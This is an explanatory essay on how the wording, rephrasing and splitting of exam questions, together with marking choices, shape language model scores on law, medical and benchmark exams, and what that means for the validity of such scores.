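# How the way of asking changes language model scores on examinations, and what this means for validity

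## What does a chatbot's exam score measure, and how can the questioner change it?

Since late 2022, researchers have been giving chatbots exams that people take, including law school finals, bar exams and medical licensing exams. A chatbot is a program that replies to typed messages using a large language model, which is a statistical model fitted to a very large body of text so that it can produce more text. The result of such a study is usually a grade or a percentage, which readers compare with the marks of human candidates.

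A human candidate gets a paper and a time limit, while a chatbot gets a prompt, which is the exam question and any instructions the researcher types around it. Elicitation is everything the questioner does to obtain an answer, including the wording, follow-up requests, second attempts and any materials supplied. The mark depends on both the model and the elicitation, and the mark alone does not show how much each contributed.

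### Twenty-four law exams in Hong Kong

An early study shows where the questioner makes choices. In *‘Words are Flowing Out Like Endless Rain Into a Paper Cup’*, Hargreaves (2023) gave ChatGPT 24 past exams or parts of exams from the law faculty of the Chinese University of Hong Kong, where Hargreaves teaches. The study used the January 9, 2023 version of ChatGPT, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-3.5. Colleagues volunteered the exams and marked ChatGPT's answers. The exams ranged from two short essay questions on utilitarianism to a three-page dispute between invented states.

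For each exam, Hargreaves opened a new chat, typed a line saying that a scenario and questions on, for instance, Hong Kong contract law would follow, pasted in the material, then copied the answers into a document and emailed it to the marker. This took no more than ten minutes per exam, while students have three hours in the hall or two to three days at home. One marker graded each exam. The marking was not blind, since every marker knew the answers came from a machine. Some had told Hargreaves beforehand that they doubted the system could handle their paper or hoped it would fail. Hargreaves concedes that this may have biased them and that some may have skimmed the answers.

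Grades ran from B+/A- to F. Three essay papers reached the top grade, four more were mostly in the B range, seven were poor but passable, and ten failed. GPT-3.5 did best on short essay questions about general or international topics and worst on long fictional scenarios that required Hong Kong statutes and cases, which its training text probably covered thinly. The grades are now out of date as a measurement of AI. Within months, Hargreaves gave three of the papers to GPT-4, and all three grades improved, with Constitutional Law rising from C/D to B/C. The study's design is less dated, because anyone who gives a chatbot an exam today faces the same decisions.

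ChatGPT got a second try at two questions. In Criminal Law, students had to discuss whether the Hong Kong courts' approach to deciding if someone had acted dishonestly remained "fit for purpose". ChatGPT's first answer treated the idiom as the name of a legal test and described that test, with invented cases. Hargreaves thought even the least interested student would notice this error, so altered the prompt slightly and sent the marker the new answer, which earned a D. In Administrative Law, students had to judge how far a quotation from two professors, about courts putting public health first during the pandemic, fitted Hong Kong. ChatGPT at first replied that it had no knowledge of how the courts had dealt with COVID-19. A more direct request, to "comment on the approach of the courts to challenges brought regarding COVID19 policies", produced an essay that also earned a D. As quoted, that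 request is easier than the exam question because it omits the comparison with the professors' view.

In the method section, Hargreaves mentions rewording one prompt, for Criminal Law. The Administrative Law case appears only in the appendix, and the main text otherwise contains only a passing remark about revising prompts "on occasion". The general policy was to submit the chatbot's answers for marking as they were, even where the legal analysis looked suspect. One answer in the undergraduate Jurisprudence paper addressed a different question from the one set, and it apparently went to the marker unchanged and got a D. The "fit for purpose" answer failed in much the same way, but the chatbot was given a second attempt at that question.

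Hargreaves split the reading material for two long exam papers across several prompts, which differs from breaking a question into smaller questions. ChatGPT struggled with the three-page scenario in Public International Law, so Hargreaves entered it in separate chunks. The marker called the first answer "bizarre" and "nonsensical", and the paper got D/F. Employment Law had a two-page scenario and three contracts, and Hargreaves entered the scenario first and then the contracts in separate prompts. The answers confused the wage rate and missed a breach of the minimum wage law, and the paper failed. Hargreaves takes the confusion as a sign that the separate prompts had not fully worked.

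Some markers also said what would have raised the grade. Hargreaves gave the Constitutional Law essay a C and said it might have got a B with a few citations to course materials. The Employment Law answers would probably have risen from F to C- if they had been fuller and had referred accurately to local legislation. The Equity and Trusts essay would have passed with a little more detail about the actual cases. One more line in the prompt could have asked for any of this, but ChatGPT had already invented cases in several papers, and asking for citations might have produced more invented cases.

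None of these tactics was tested against a control. A test of rewording would need to run the old and new wording several times each, on the same model and with the same marker. The marker in Criminal Law graded only the second answer, so the size of any gain is unknown. In Employment Law, the exam also had a long scenario and tested local law, and either could have caused the poor result without the splitting. Hargreaves compares two exams that dealt with pandemic measures. ChatGPT managed a passable answer more easily in Constitutional Law, where the exam included the text of the regulations, than in Administrative Law, where it did not. This suggests that supplying material helps, but because the questions also differed, it doesn't show how much.

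### How a prompt becomes an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a number for every token in its vocabulary, with a higher number for a likelier continuation. The program turns these numbers into probabilities, draws one token according to them, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation on the longer text. If zᵢ is the number for token i, the usual formula is

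pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

where T is a setting called the temperature. Suppose only two tokens are in play, with numbers 2 and 1. At a temperature of 1 the first has a 73% chance and the second 27%. At 0.5 the split is 88 to 12, and as the temperature approaches zero the program takes the first token every time.

Every word of the prompt can affect which words the model is likely to produce next. An opening line about Hong Kong contract law makes Hong Kong terms more likely in the answer, even if the training text contained little Hong Kong law. An idiom such as "fit for purpose" can steer the answer towards the wrong subject. In a chat, the answer also depends on earlier messages and the model's own replies, so a mistake about the first part of a scenario can carry over into the answer about the last part.

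The same prompt can also give different answers, as Hargreaves noted in 2023. One different token near the start, such as "yes" instead of "no", can lead the rest of the essay to argue the other side. A study that runs each question once has a sample of only one answer per question. If a model produces a passing answer to a question in 60% of runs, two researchers who each ask once will disagree about whether it passed 48% of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4), even with the same model, prompt and marking.

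Setting the temperature to zero reduces the variation in a model's outputs but does not eliminate it. Outputs still vary, for instance because of how a provider batches requests from many users, according to *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government AI institutes with ten members. Some current models run only at their default temperature. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026) measured its models' general ability at temperature zero where possible, but had to use the default for Kimi-K2.6, Claude-Fable-5.1 and GPT-5.6-Sol.

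Developers have trained some newer models, called reasoning models, to reason at length before they answer, without being told to. The user can typically adjust how much reasoning the model does, and a researcher who doesn't is using the default setting. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science says that more effort generally improves performance at a higher cost, so in its guidance it asks evaluators to report the setting next to the score.

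### How an answer becomes a mark

In a multiple-choice exam, the model picks from listed options, and its score is the share of picks that match the answer key. Guessing among four options yields 25% on average, so a score of 40% is only 15 percentage points better than guessing. Marking is mostly straightforward, but the researcher must decide how to score a reply that names two options or none.

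Someone has to mark a written answer, either as a whole or against a rubric, which lists what a good answer contains and gives credit for each item. *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026) used the first method. Seven law faculty members, one for each subject, scored model-written essays out of 100 and placed them in bands such as "Excellent" (75 or above) and "Poor" (below 42). As in the Hong Kong example, each mark depended on one expert's opinion.

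How far would a second expert agree? The term for this is reliability, the degree to which a score would repeat if someone made the measurement again. Researchers commonly express it as a coefficient that runs from 0, where the scores are pure noise, to 1. Nagl (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of research on marking written law answers, reports a 1968 study in which 17 American law professors graded the same essays without a scoring guide. A single professor's grade had a reliability of .58, and the average of all 17 had .96. A standard formula links the two figures. If one marker has reliability r, the average of k markers has

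rₖ = k·r / (1 + (k − 1)·r)

With r = .58 and k = 17, the formula gives a reliability of .96, as the study found. It gives .73 for two markers and .81 for three, so even a second marker would have made the Hong Kong grades considerably more reliable.

Later evidence also casts doubt on relying on a single marker. A more recent benchmark of German case solutions found .63 for a single reviewer. In another German study, 15 or 16 correctors marked each of 15 practice scripts on a scale from 0 to 18 points. The average gap between a script's best and worst grade was 6.47 points, more than a third of the scale, though two correctors picked at random would usually be closer. In Hong Kong, one marker thought the Land Law answers looked like a C on a first skim but gave them an F after reading them more closely.

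Nagl also cites studies in which longer answers and those with more legal jargon got higher grades. A chatbot will add length and jargon on request, so the questioner can change the mark without changing the quality of the legal analysis.

Multiple-choice and essay questions measure different things, so a claim that a model passed an exam should say which part it passed. By one estimate cited in Nagl's survey, GPT-4 scored at about the 62nd percentile on the American bar exam overall, but at about the 42nd on the essays. In another study from the survey, law students who used GPT-4 gained 29 percentile points on multiple-choice questions but none on essays.

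### Whether a score supports what people say about it

A test's construct is the ability it is meant to measure. In *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, the psychologist Samuel Messick (1995) argued that validity is a property of the meaning someone gives to the scores, not of the test itself. He added that a score depends on the questions, on whoever is answering them and on the context of the assessment. Validity is the degree to which evidence supports a stated interpretation of the score. The same D in Criminal Law can be good evidence for one statement about ChatGPT and poor evidence for another.

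Kane (2013), in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, turned this into a procedure in which the evaluator writes out the chain of inferences from the answers to the conclusion, then checks the support for each link. For the Hong Kong exams, the chain might be that (1) the marker's grade reflects the quality of the answer, (2) another run and another marker would give about the same grade, (3) other law papers of this kind would too, and (4) GPT-3.5 therefore has, or lacks, a certain skill in law. Hargreaves offers some evidence for the first link and hardly any for the second. Kane adds that more ambitious claims need more support, and the last link is by far the most ambitious.

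Most AI researchers report benchmark results as if they were capabilities, according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), so a model that does well on mathematics problems counts as having mathematical ability. Messick instead treats a test score as one of many indicators of the construct, and describes two ways it can mislead.

One problem is construct underrepresentation, where a test leaves out important parts of the ability it is meant to measure. If the bar exam is meant to measure readiness to serve clients, for example, it covers that poorly, because its questions do not represent the work lawyers do, as *Promises and pitfalls of artificial intelligence for legal applications* (2024) points out. This weakness also exists for human candidates, but it is worse for a model, because a person who passes has normally also been through law school,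 and the examiners rely on that training without testing it.

Elicitation mostly affects scores through construct-irrelevant variance, or differences in scores that come from something other than the ability being tested. It can raise or lower scores. Messick's example of irrelevant difficulty is a test of subject knowledge that requires so much reading that weak readers score too low. Irrelevant easiness arises when stray clues let people answer correctly without the ability, or when a reading test uses a passage they already know well.

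The Hong Kong choices fit these categories, though people could reasonably disagree about which. If the construct is knowledge of the law on dishonesty, the idiom in the Criminal Law question that led to a wrong answer is irrelevant difficulty, and rewording the question makes the grade more accurate. But a student who misreads a question in the exam hall has no professor to rephrase it. On that view, the second attempt is irrelevant easiness, and the grade includes a little of Hargreaves's own knowledge, since asking again took someone who could recognise that the legal test in the first answer was fictional. Hargreaves would reply that any student could have spotted the error. That may be true here, but it is less likely for a misstated rule in trusts law.

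Splitting the Employment Law file raises the same difficulty. Getting text into a chat window has nothing to do with employment law, but keeping track of a scenario and three contracts at once is arguably part of a lawyer's skill. Messick calls the question of what counts as irrelevant "tricky and contentious" and answers it case by case. For example, skill in communicating mathematical ideas may be irrelevant to a test of mathematical knowledge but belong to a broader construct such as "mathematical power". A researcher therefore has to name the construct before judging whether a particular prompt distorted the score.

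Repeating the question does not remove the effect of its wording either. If someone submitted the original "fit for purpose" question a hundred times and had three markers grade every answer, chance differences between runs and markers would largely cancel out, and the average would be very stable. But the idiom would still affect every run, so the score would be reliable but a poor measure of knowledge of the law on dishonesty.

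### Three claims a score can serve

Readers of an exam study tend to want one of three things from the number, and studies often leave open which one they offer.

A chatbot's exam score can be used to support three different claims. The first is about what a user gets by pasting in the question. To test this, the questioner uses a minimal prompt, which is the exam question as the candidates saw it, with no added instruction. The second is about what an ordinary user gets in conversation, where people explain the task, notice some bad answers and ask for more. This score measures a person and a model working together, so it will differ between a first-year student and a professor. The third is about the most the model can do with the best prompt and settings anyone can find.

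The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science makes a similar distinction in its guidance. An evaluator who wants to know how a system performs in practice should imitate the conditions of use, including the style of interaction. An evaluator who wants to know the upper bound of its performance may have to adjust the prompt over successive runs, for instance to reduce refusals or misunderstandings of the task. A poorly suited prompt reveals little about what the model could do with a better one.

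Hargreaves's grades fall between the first two claims. The stated aim was to learn how a student might use ChatGPT, which involves conversation, and the two rewordings fit that aim. But the paper describes its results as "bare-minimum", which fits the decision to send on suspect answers unchanged. Even the questions that were not reworded weren't strictly minimal prompts, because ChatGPT was also given an opening line about the topic. Hargreaves also thinks an average student could have improved on the results without much effort. That is plausible given the markers' comments on citations and detail, but it wasn't tested with students.

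The F in Employment Law is very weak evidence of the limit of what GPT-3.5 could do, because nobody looked for a better way of asking. The B+/A- in International Tax Law, if the marker was right, shows that the model could do at least that well on that paper, and a better prompt could only have raised the grade. In conversation, however, a user who objects to a correct answer may get a worse one in return.

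## How much does rewording a question change the score?

Hargreaves had no control for the two reworded questions, but other researchers have measured the effect of rewording by giving models many versions of the same test. The effects they found range from less than half a percentage point to more than seventy, largely because they changed different things and scored the answers differently.

### What counts as rephrasing

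People use "rephrasing" to mean at least three kinds of change. Here is an invented contract law exam question, with an example of each kind.

| Version | What the model receives |
|---|---|
| Original | Ann posts a letter accepting Ben's offer. The letter never arrives. Is there a contract? |
| Paraphrase | Ben makes Ann an offer. She mails her acceptance, but it goes missing on the way. Do they have a contract? |
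| Clarification | Ann posts a letter accepting Ben's offer, as Ben had invited her to do. The letter never arrives. Is there a contract under English law? |
| Rewrite by the model | Under the postal rule, which makes an acceptance effective on posting, did Ann and Ben form a contract even though her letter never arrived? |

A paraphrase keeps the meaning, so a candidate needs the same knowledge to answer it, whereas a clarification adds information. This clarification names the legal system and settles a factual question that a careful candidate would have raised, which prevents a misunderstanding but also leaves the candidate less to work out.

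In a model-written rewrite, the researcher tells a model to restate the question before it is answered. The rewrite in the table names the rule that the candidate was supposed to remember. The tested model supplied that knowledge if it wrote the rewrite itself, but if a stronger model wrote it, the score may reflect knowledge that the tested model lacks.

Prompt sensitivity is how much a model's score varies between prompts that ask for the same thing, so strictly speaking, only paraphrases can reveal it. Rewording only after a bad answer, as Hargreaves did, also gives the model another attempt.

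Some researchers reword the exam question, while others reword only the instructions around it, such as "Choose the best answer from the options below".

### Why a paraphrase can change the score

Replacing a word with a synonym changes the tokens the model reads, which shifts the probabilities of what it writes next. The shift is usually too small to change the answer, but it can be enough when two answers are almost equally likely. Some phrases are also far more common in the training text than their synonyms, so the model has stronger associations with them.

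*Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) compared the likelihood scores that older models, such as GPT-2, gave to two versions of a sentence. Scores for active and passive versions correlated at .79 to .93, depending on the model, where 1 is perfect agreement. When the two versions instead used synonyms or near-synonyms for the subject, verb and object, the correlation was only .27 to .56, far lower than for human ratings.

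A harmless change of wording can also lose the model a mark because of the scoring method. In exact matching, a program compares the reply with a stored answer, and may mark a reply wrong if it gives the right option's text instead of its letter. In log-likelihood scoring, the program compares the probabilities that the model gives to the listed options and treats the most probable option as the model's choice, without reading a reply. If the model would have begun its reply with a sentence of explanation, those probabilities can be a poor guide to the answer it would have reached.

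### Rewording the instructions

The largest reported effects come from changes to instructions. In *State of What Art?*, Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) tested 20 models on 39 tasks from three benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions). For two of the benchmarks, they had GPT-3.5 paraphrase the instructions and checked the paraphrases by hand, which left about 240 usable wordings per task on one and 175 on the other. They ran each wording on 100 items. For the third, they used 7 to 12 human-written wordings per task.

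Many of the tasks were simple word puzzles, such as writing a word that lacks a given letter. Changing "excludes" to "lacks" in the instruction lowered the accuracy of Flan-T5-large by 28 percentage points on average, but raised that of a larger version, Flan-T5-XL, by 46. GPT-3.5 Turbo picked the longer of two words 4% of the time with one instruction, and 70% of the time when the two words were put in quotation marks. Wording also affected which model looked best. On 15 of the 25 tasks with generated paraphrases, at least one pair of instructions produced mostly opposite rankings of the models.

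The examples are striking partly because the researchers selected them from a very large number of pairs. The 4% is also suspicious, since guessing between two words should give about 50%. The model was probably producing replies that the scoring script did not accept. The researchers found an apparent error in the script for another task. On the other two benchmarks, they required an exact match, which they concede is "somewhat strict".

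For four OpenAI models, the benchmarks' own instructions produced higher scores than the estimated average of the paraphrases in 72.5% of cases, possibly because the training text included the original instructions. Mizrahi and colleagues concluded that a single wording is a poor basis for comparing models and recommended using many.

Habba, Arviv and colleagues (2025), in *DOVE*, separated wording from the other features of a multiple-choice prompt. They combined 13 phrasings of the instruction, 6 kinds of option label, 7 separators between options, 6 orders of the options, and either zero or five worked examples before the question. This gives 6,552 versions of each question (13 × 6 × 7 × 6 × 2). Using only small models, they collected more than 250 million answers to 7,800 questions.

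Averaged over the other features of the prompt, the choice of phrasing changed Mistral's score by 8 percentage points. The accuracy of another model, OLMo, ranged from 1% to 99% on a commonsense test, but this may be due to the order of the answer options rather than the wording. One of the orders always puts the correct option first. A model that always picks the first option would score 100% with that order, regardless of its ability, and close to zero with an order that never puts the correct option first.

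### Rewording the questions

*Same Meaning, Different Scores* (Kostić, Fallon and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models at temperature zero on the original version of each test and two reworded copies. A language model made the copies, one with synonyms and one with different sentence structures, such as passive instead of active. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of nearly 16,000 questions across many academic subjects, synonyms lowered accuracy by 7.72 percentage points on average and new sentence structures by 1.64. GPT-5-mini scored 80.0% on the original questions and 9.3 points lower on the version with synonyms.

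Kostić and colleagues describe both changes as preserving meaning, but their example casts doubt on this. The question is which approach expresses Abraham Maslow's idea that some motives are more important to survival than others. In the altered copy, the correct option, "Hierarchy of needs", became "Ladder of necessities", and the wrong option "Expectancy-value" became "Anticipation-benefit". The original options are names of theories, and a psychology student would also struggle with the new ones. The researchers told the rewriting model to keep technical terms, but they don't report that a person checked whether it did.

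The loss of technical terms could also help explain why scores on MMLU fell more for larger models than for smaller ones (the correlation between model size and the drop in score was .84). If a model can't use the name of a theory to answer a question, changing that name won't lower its score. The smallest model in the study started at 13.3%, below chance, and gained 0.3 points.

*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) found much smaller effects with paraphrases that people had checked. GPT-4o reworded the questions of six multiple-choice tests, including MMLU, in three ways. Three experts in AI rated the paraphrases on a five-point scale, and about 98% of their ratings were a 4 or 5. The table shows average accuracy across the six tests, in percent, for five of the eight models.

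| Model | Original | Synonyms | New sentence structure | Free rewording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.64 | 78.56 | 78.26 | 78.71 |
| GPT-5 (minimal reasoning) | 73.97 | 69.14 | 68.31 | 69.42 |
| Qwen3-32B | 81.53 | 81.08 | 81.04 | 81.30 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 66.41 | 65.58 | 65.53 | 65.83 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43.48 | 46.21 | 45.26 | 46.71 |

Both groups tested Llama-3.3-70B, which allows a rough comparison. Replacing words with synonyms lowered its score by 9.3 points on MMLU in the study by Kostić and colleagues, but by only 0.83 points across Brittlebench's six tests. The different tests may explain some of this gap, but I expect the renamed theories explain more.

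GPT-5 is the exception, with losses of around 5 points. The researchers ran it with minimal reasoning, and the 95% confidence interval for its largest loss is wide, from 0.69 to 12.35 points. Adding spaces around punctuation, without changing any words, also lowered its score by 3.68 points, so much of the loss may have little to do with vocabulary. Llama-3.1-8B did better on the paraphrases than on the originals. Romanou and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o may make questions easier by standardising their language.

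Brittlebench's headline figure is a fall in performance of about 21%. This matches the result for Llama-3.1-8B, whose accuracy fell from 43.48% to 21.87% when the researchers put five quotation marks before and after the text. The figure does not come from paraphrasing. Typing errors also lowered every model's score more than paraphrasing did, and they lowered Claude Opus 4.5's by 4.28 points.

### How Brittlebench separates difficulty from wording

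A model's answers to a test vary for two reasons. Some questions are harder than others, and the same question can get a right answer in one version and a wrong answer in another. Romanou and colleagues separate the two with a standard formula. Let Y be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, D the question and P the version of the prompt. Then

Var(Y) = Var_D(E_P[Y | D]) + E_D[Var_P(Y | D)]

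The first term on the right is the variance between the questions' average scores, which reflects differences in difficulty. The second is the average variance within a question, which reflects the effect of changing the prompt. If the model answers a question correctly in a fraction p of its versions, the variance within that question is p(1 − p).

Suppose a model answers four questions in four versions each:

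| | Version A | Version B | Version C | Version D | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Question 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Question 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Question 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.00 |
| Exam score | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | |

Half of all the answers are correct, so the total variance is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The variance is 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875 within each of questions 2 and 3 and zero within the other two, so the average variance within a question is about 0.094. The prompt's share of the total is therefore 0.094 / 0.25, or 37.5%. Romanou and colleagues call this share the brittleness score. It is substantial here, even though the exam score is 50% whichever version the researcher uses.

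In Brittlebench, the prompt's share was roughly half for most of the open-weight models, which anyone can download, and more than a quarter for Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. These figures combine all the changes, including typos, deleted words and stray quotation marks, so they do not isolate the effect of paraphrasing.

These figures also include some chance variation, because Romanou and colleagues ran each version only once and the formula attributes any difference between runs to the prompt. They therefore treat the prompt's share as an upper bound.

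### Medical questions

Alkaeed (2026), in *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare*, reworded 100 questions from a medical multiple-choice benchmark and gave them to five older models, including GPT-3.5. Alkaeed concludes that "minor phrasing changes can produce harmful outputs", but the results only weakly support this. The share of valid responses from GPT-3.5 fell from 99.23% to 96.12% with substituted terms and to 94.20% with altered structure. In the conclusion, Alkaeed describes figures like these as accuracy, although a valid response can still be wrong. Other measures compare the response's text with a reference answer, which can miss a clinically important difference such as a "not". At least one substitution also changed the question's meaning, by replacing "auscultation" (listening to sounds inside the body) with "stethoscope".

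Kostić and colleagues provide better clinical evidence. They also reworded AMEGA, a set of 20 physician-written cases with 135 open-ended questions, where each case is worth up to 50 points. Replacing words with synonyms lowered the average score by 1.25 points, and changing the sentence structure lowered it by 0.54. With synonyms, Gemini 2.5 Flash lost only 0.1 points, while Mistral Large lost 2.4.

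A language model marked those answers against a list of criteria, and its instructions can also be worded in different ways. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) examines whether a model gives an answer the same score under five rubrics with similar meanings.

### Is the scoring to blame?

Hua, Tang and colleagues argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) that much of the reported sensitivity comes from rigid scoring. They gave seven models six tests, each with 12 versions of the instructions. The questions stayed the same, but the instructions varied in wording, answer format and how they requested a reply. Where a conventional scoring method existed, they compared it with a judge, usually Gemini 2.0 Flash. The judge received the question, the correct answer and the model's reply, and decided whether the reply matched the answer in meaning.

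On ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice science test, Gemma-2's accuracy under log-likelihood scoring ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the instructions. The standard deviation was 28 percentage points, compared with half a point with the judge. For the four models scored both ways, the average correlation between the rankings from two versions of the instructions rose from .30 with log-likelihood scoring to .92 with the judge. On a mathematics test, where the conventional program could recognise equivalent expressions, its rankings were about as stable as the judge's.

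The improvement was smaller on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, where the ranking correlation for the same four models rose from .15 to .50. Hua and colleagues also report .90 for this test, but that figure includes three commercial models that have no conventional scores for comparison.

Their human check shows more variation than the averages do. For each test, people marked one model's answers to 50 questions under all 12 versions of the instructions. The 12 answers were all correct or all wrong on 73% of the questions. At least one version changed the result on the other 27%, and on 48% of the GPQA Diamond questions. One differing answer out of 12 is enough to put a question in this group, but Hua and colleagues still understate the variation when they call it minimal.

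Both sides can be right, because individual answers can change while the average stays the same. Hua and colleagues make a strong case that conventional scoring caused most of the swings in average scores on several of their tests. Their argument also casts doubt on the most extreme results from Mizrahi and colleagues, who relied on scripts and exact matching. It applies less to DOVE, which takes the option closest in meaning to the reply as the model's answer. Brittlebench extracts only a letter from a designated place in the reply, so some of the score drops it reports may be formatting failures. But Hua and colleagues never reworded the questions, so their results don't show the effect of rewording.

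Changed answers cancel out more on longer exams. If the average variance within a question is 0.094, as in the four-question example, and a new wording affects each question independently, the standard deviation of the score across wordings is √(0.094/n) for an exam with n questions. This is about 1 percentage point for 1,000 questions, but nearly 10 points for 10 questions. Stable scores on large benchmarks are therefore weak evidence that scores on a law exam with three or four questions will be stable.

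### Letting the model rewrite the question

In *Rephrase and Respond*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found that GPT-4 did badly on questions such as "Was Abraham Lincoln born in an even month?" Its explanations showed that it sometimes took an even month to be one with an even number of days. So the researchers added "Rephrase and expand the question, and respond" to the prompt. They also tried a two-step method, where one model rewrites the question and then the same model or another one receives both versions and answers.

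In one rewrite of the Lincoln question, GPT-4 specified that the months run from 1 for January to 12 for December. This clarifies the question, although the model supplied the added information. With GPT-4 in October 2023, both methods raised accuracy across ten tasks. The gain was marginal on commonsense questions but very large on a task that asks for the last letters of several names, where the two-step method reached almost 100%. That task has no obvious ambiguity, so clearer wording may not fully explain the gain. The longer prompt may also have led the model to work through the names more carefully.

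Weaker models gained less from rewriting questions, and on some tasks they did slightly worse. GPT-3.5 rewrote the Lincoln question to ask about a month with an even number of days, which built the misunderstanding into the question. Vicuna-13B, a small open-weight model, changed "yesterday" to "today" in a question about dates. Vicuna did better with GPT-4's rewrites, scoring 60.91% with them and 50.91% with its own on questions about whether a sentence about sport is plausible. An exam study that reported the higher score as Vicuna's would be giving Vicuna credit for GPT-4's help.

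Deng and colleagues argue that rewriting makes a test fairer, because some benchmark questions contain ambiguities that people don't notice. Their argument is reasonable when the ambiguity has nothing to do with the ability under test, as with even months, but less convincing for a law exam, where candidates are often expected to work out what a question means.

Brittlebench tested later models, and one of its changes was to add an explanatory paraphrase to the prompt. This lowered accuracy for the stronger models, by 1.56 points for Claude Opus 4.5, 4.75 for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning and 0.32 for Qwen3-32B, but raised it by 2.14 points for the older Llama-3.1-70B. The evidence on Rephrase and Respond is indirect, because the models did not rewrite the questions themselves.

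## What does splitting a question into parts change?

Giving a model an exam question in pieces can change the task, even if the wording stays the same. Splitting can refer to several practices, which affect the mark in different ways.

Chunking means cutting up a text that is too long to enter at once, as Hargreaves did with a three-page scenario, while keeping the question itself whole. A researcher can also enter an exam's own sub-questions one at a time, so that the model answers part (a) before it gets part (b). The candidates had the same parts. Splitting matters most for validity when a researcher breaks up a question that the examiners left undivided, because the model is then given steps that the candidates had to find for themselves. For example, "Advise Ann" might become three questions about whether Ann has a contract, whether Ben broke it and what she can recover.

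### Cutting up a long text

A model's context window limits how many tokens it can take in at once, which was a practical problem for early exam studies. In *ChatGPT Goes to Law School*, Choi, Hickman and colleagues (2023) gave ChatGPT four final exams from the University of Minnesota Law School. If an essay question was very long, they entered the facts first, typed "Summarize", and then asked for the essay. They concede that summarising reduces the factual detail in the answer. This matters in a law exam, where a single date can decide an issue.

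Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) analyse the losses from chunking in *When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?* In their system, several copies of a model each read one chunk, and another copy combines the results. The share of the ideal score that survives is

ρ = ρ_task × ρ_agg × ρ_model

Here ρ_task is the share of the ideal score that remains even when every chunk is handled perfectly, since some information depends on links between chunks. ρ_agg is the share that remains after mistakes in combining the results, and ρ_model is the share that remains after mistakes within the chunks. If these shares are 90%, 95% and 90%, multiplying them gives a final score of 77% of the ideal.

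One of their tasks is to find the second smallest number in a long list. A copy that reports only the second smallest number in its own chunk may leave out the answer, so each copy has to report its two smallest. Similarly, in a contract exam, a clause on page one may matter only because of an email on page three, and nothing in the first chunk shows that the clause is worth keeping.

Splitting a text into chunks can still help, because models do worse as the text gets longer. Xu and colleagues found that on very long inputs, weaker models working on chunks could beat GPT-4o given the whole text at once. But in their lookup task, accuracy fell rapidly only beyond tens of thousands of tokens, and a three-page scenario has perhaps two thousand.

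In a chat, the earlier chunks normally stay in the model's context, but the model replies to every message and may commit to an answer before it has all the facts. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) measured this by taking complete tasks and having a simulated user reveal the facts one message at a time. In one task, the user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for a snowball fight, and only later mentions that he makes 20 snowballs an hour, needs 60 and loses 2 to melting every 15 minutes.

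Across 15 models and six kinds of task, scores were 39% lower on average when the question was split over several messages than when the model got everything in one. Giving the model the same pieces in a single bulleted list kept about 95% of the original score, so most of the loss came from delivering them gradually. The models often guessed at missing facts, proposed a solution too early and then relied on it too heavily. Two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did about as badly as the rest.

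Restating all the facts in a final message raised GPT-4o's average on four of the tasks from 59.1 to 76.6, well below the 93.0 it scored when given the whole task at once. A researcher who has to split a question into parts should therefore expect somewhat lower scores, even if the model has every fact by the end. The models in this experiment were not told that more facts were coming, so telling a model to wait for the rest may help.

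### Entering the exam's own parts

Entering an exam's sub-questions separately is less risky, because each one is usually already a complete question. *ChatGPT sits the DFPH exam* (Davies, Wilson and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-3.5 in February 2023 on the first paper of an exam that UK public health trainees must pass. The researchers took 119 question parts from seven past versions of that paper and entered them one at a time, following the examiners' divisions. Two active examiners marked the answers to four of the versions without knowing which came from ChatGPT. It passed three of the four and averaged 5.9 out of 10 per question, compared with 6.47 for a small set of trainees' answers.

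Davies and colleagues also edited some questions. Where the exam asked about "a particular country" or "a particular public health strategy", they named one, such as an obesity strategy, so that the answer would fit the topics the exam covers. Candidates have to choose their own example, and choosing one they know well is part of exam technique. The edit may have kept the model from choosing a worse example or a better one. The researchers report no marks for the unedited versions, so the size of the effect is unknown.

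The study excluded undivided 10-mark questions, which the exam no longer uses, so the marks don't show how ChatGPT would have done on them. It also excluded questions with images. The four marked papers lost 12 of their 40 questions, leaving an average of seven per paper, but the pass rule still allowed two failed questions.

Davies and colleagues did not compare their method with entering whole questions, but *ScienceArena* (2026), a benchmark built from recent science olympiads, includes such a comparison. Models solved physics and chemistry problems either in one reply or one sub-question at a time, with the earlier exchange still in view. They did better working part by part in all 16 comparisons shown, probably because each part gets a full answer, whereas a single reply must fit everything within one length limit.

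This gain doesn't come from the researcher's knowledge, because the candidates had the same sub-questions. Splitting the question does give the model a new allowance of text for each part, while each student has one time limit for the whole paper. But entering the parts separately can also put the model at a disadvantage, because a student can read ahead, and part (c) often hints at the answer to part (b).

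### When to start a fresh conversation

Davies and colleagues cleared the session after each question to keep earlier answers from influencing later ones. That makes sense for unrelated questions. But if part (b) builds on part (a), clearing the session also removes the scenario and the answer to part (a), so the researcher has to supply them again.

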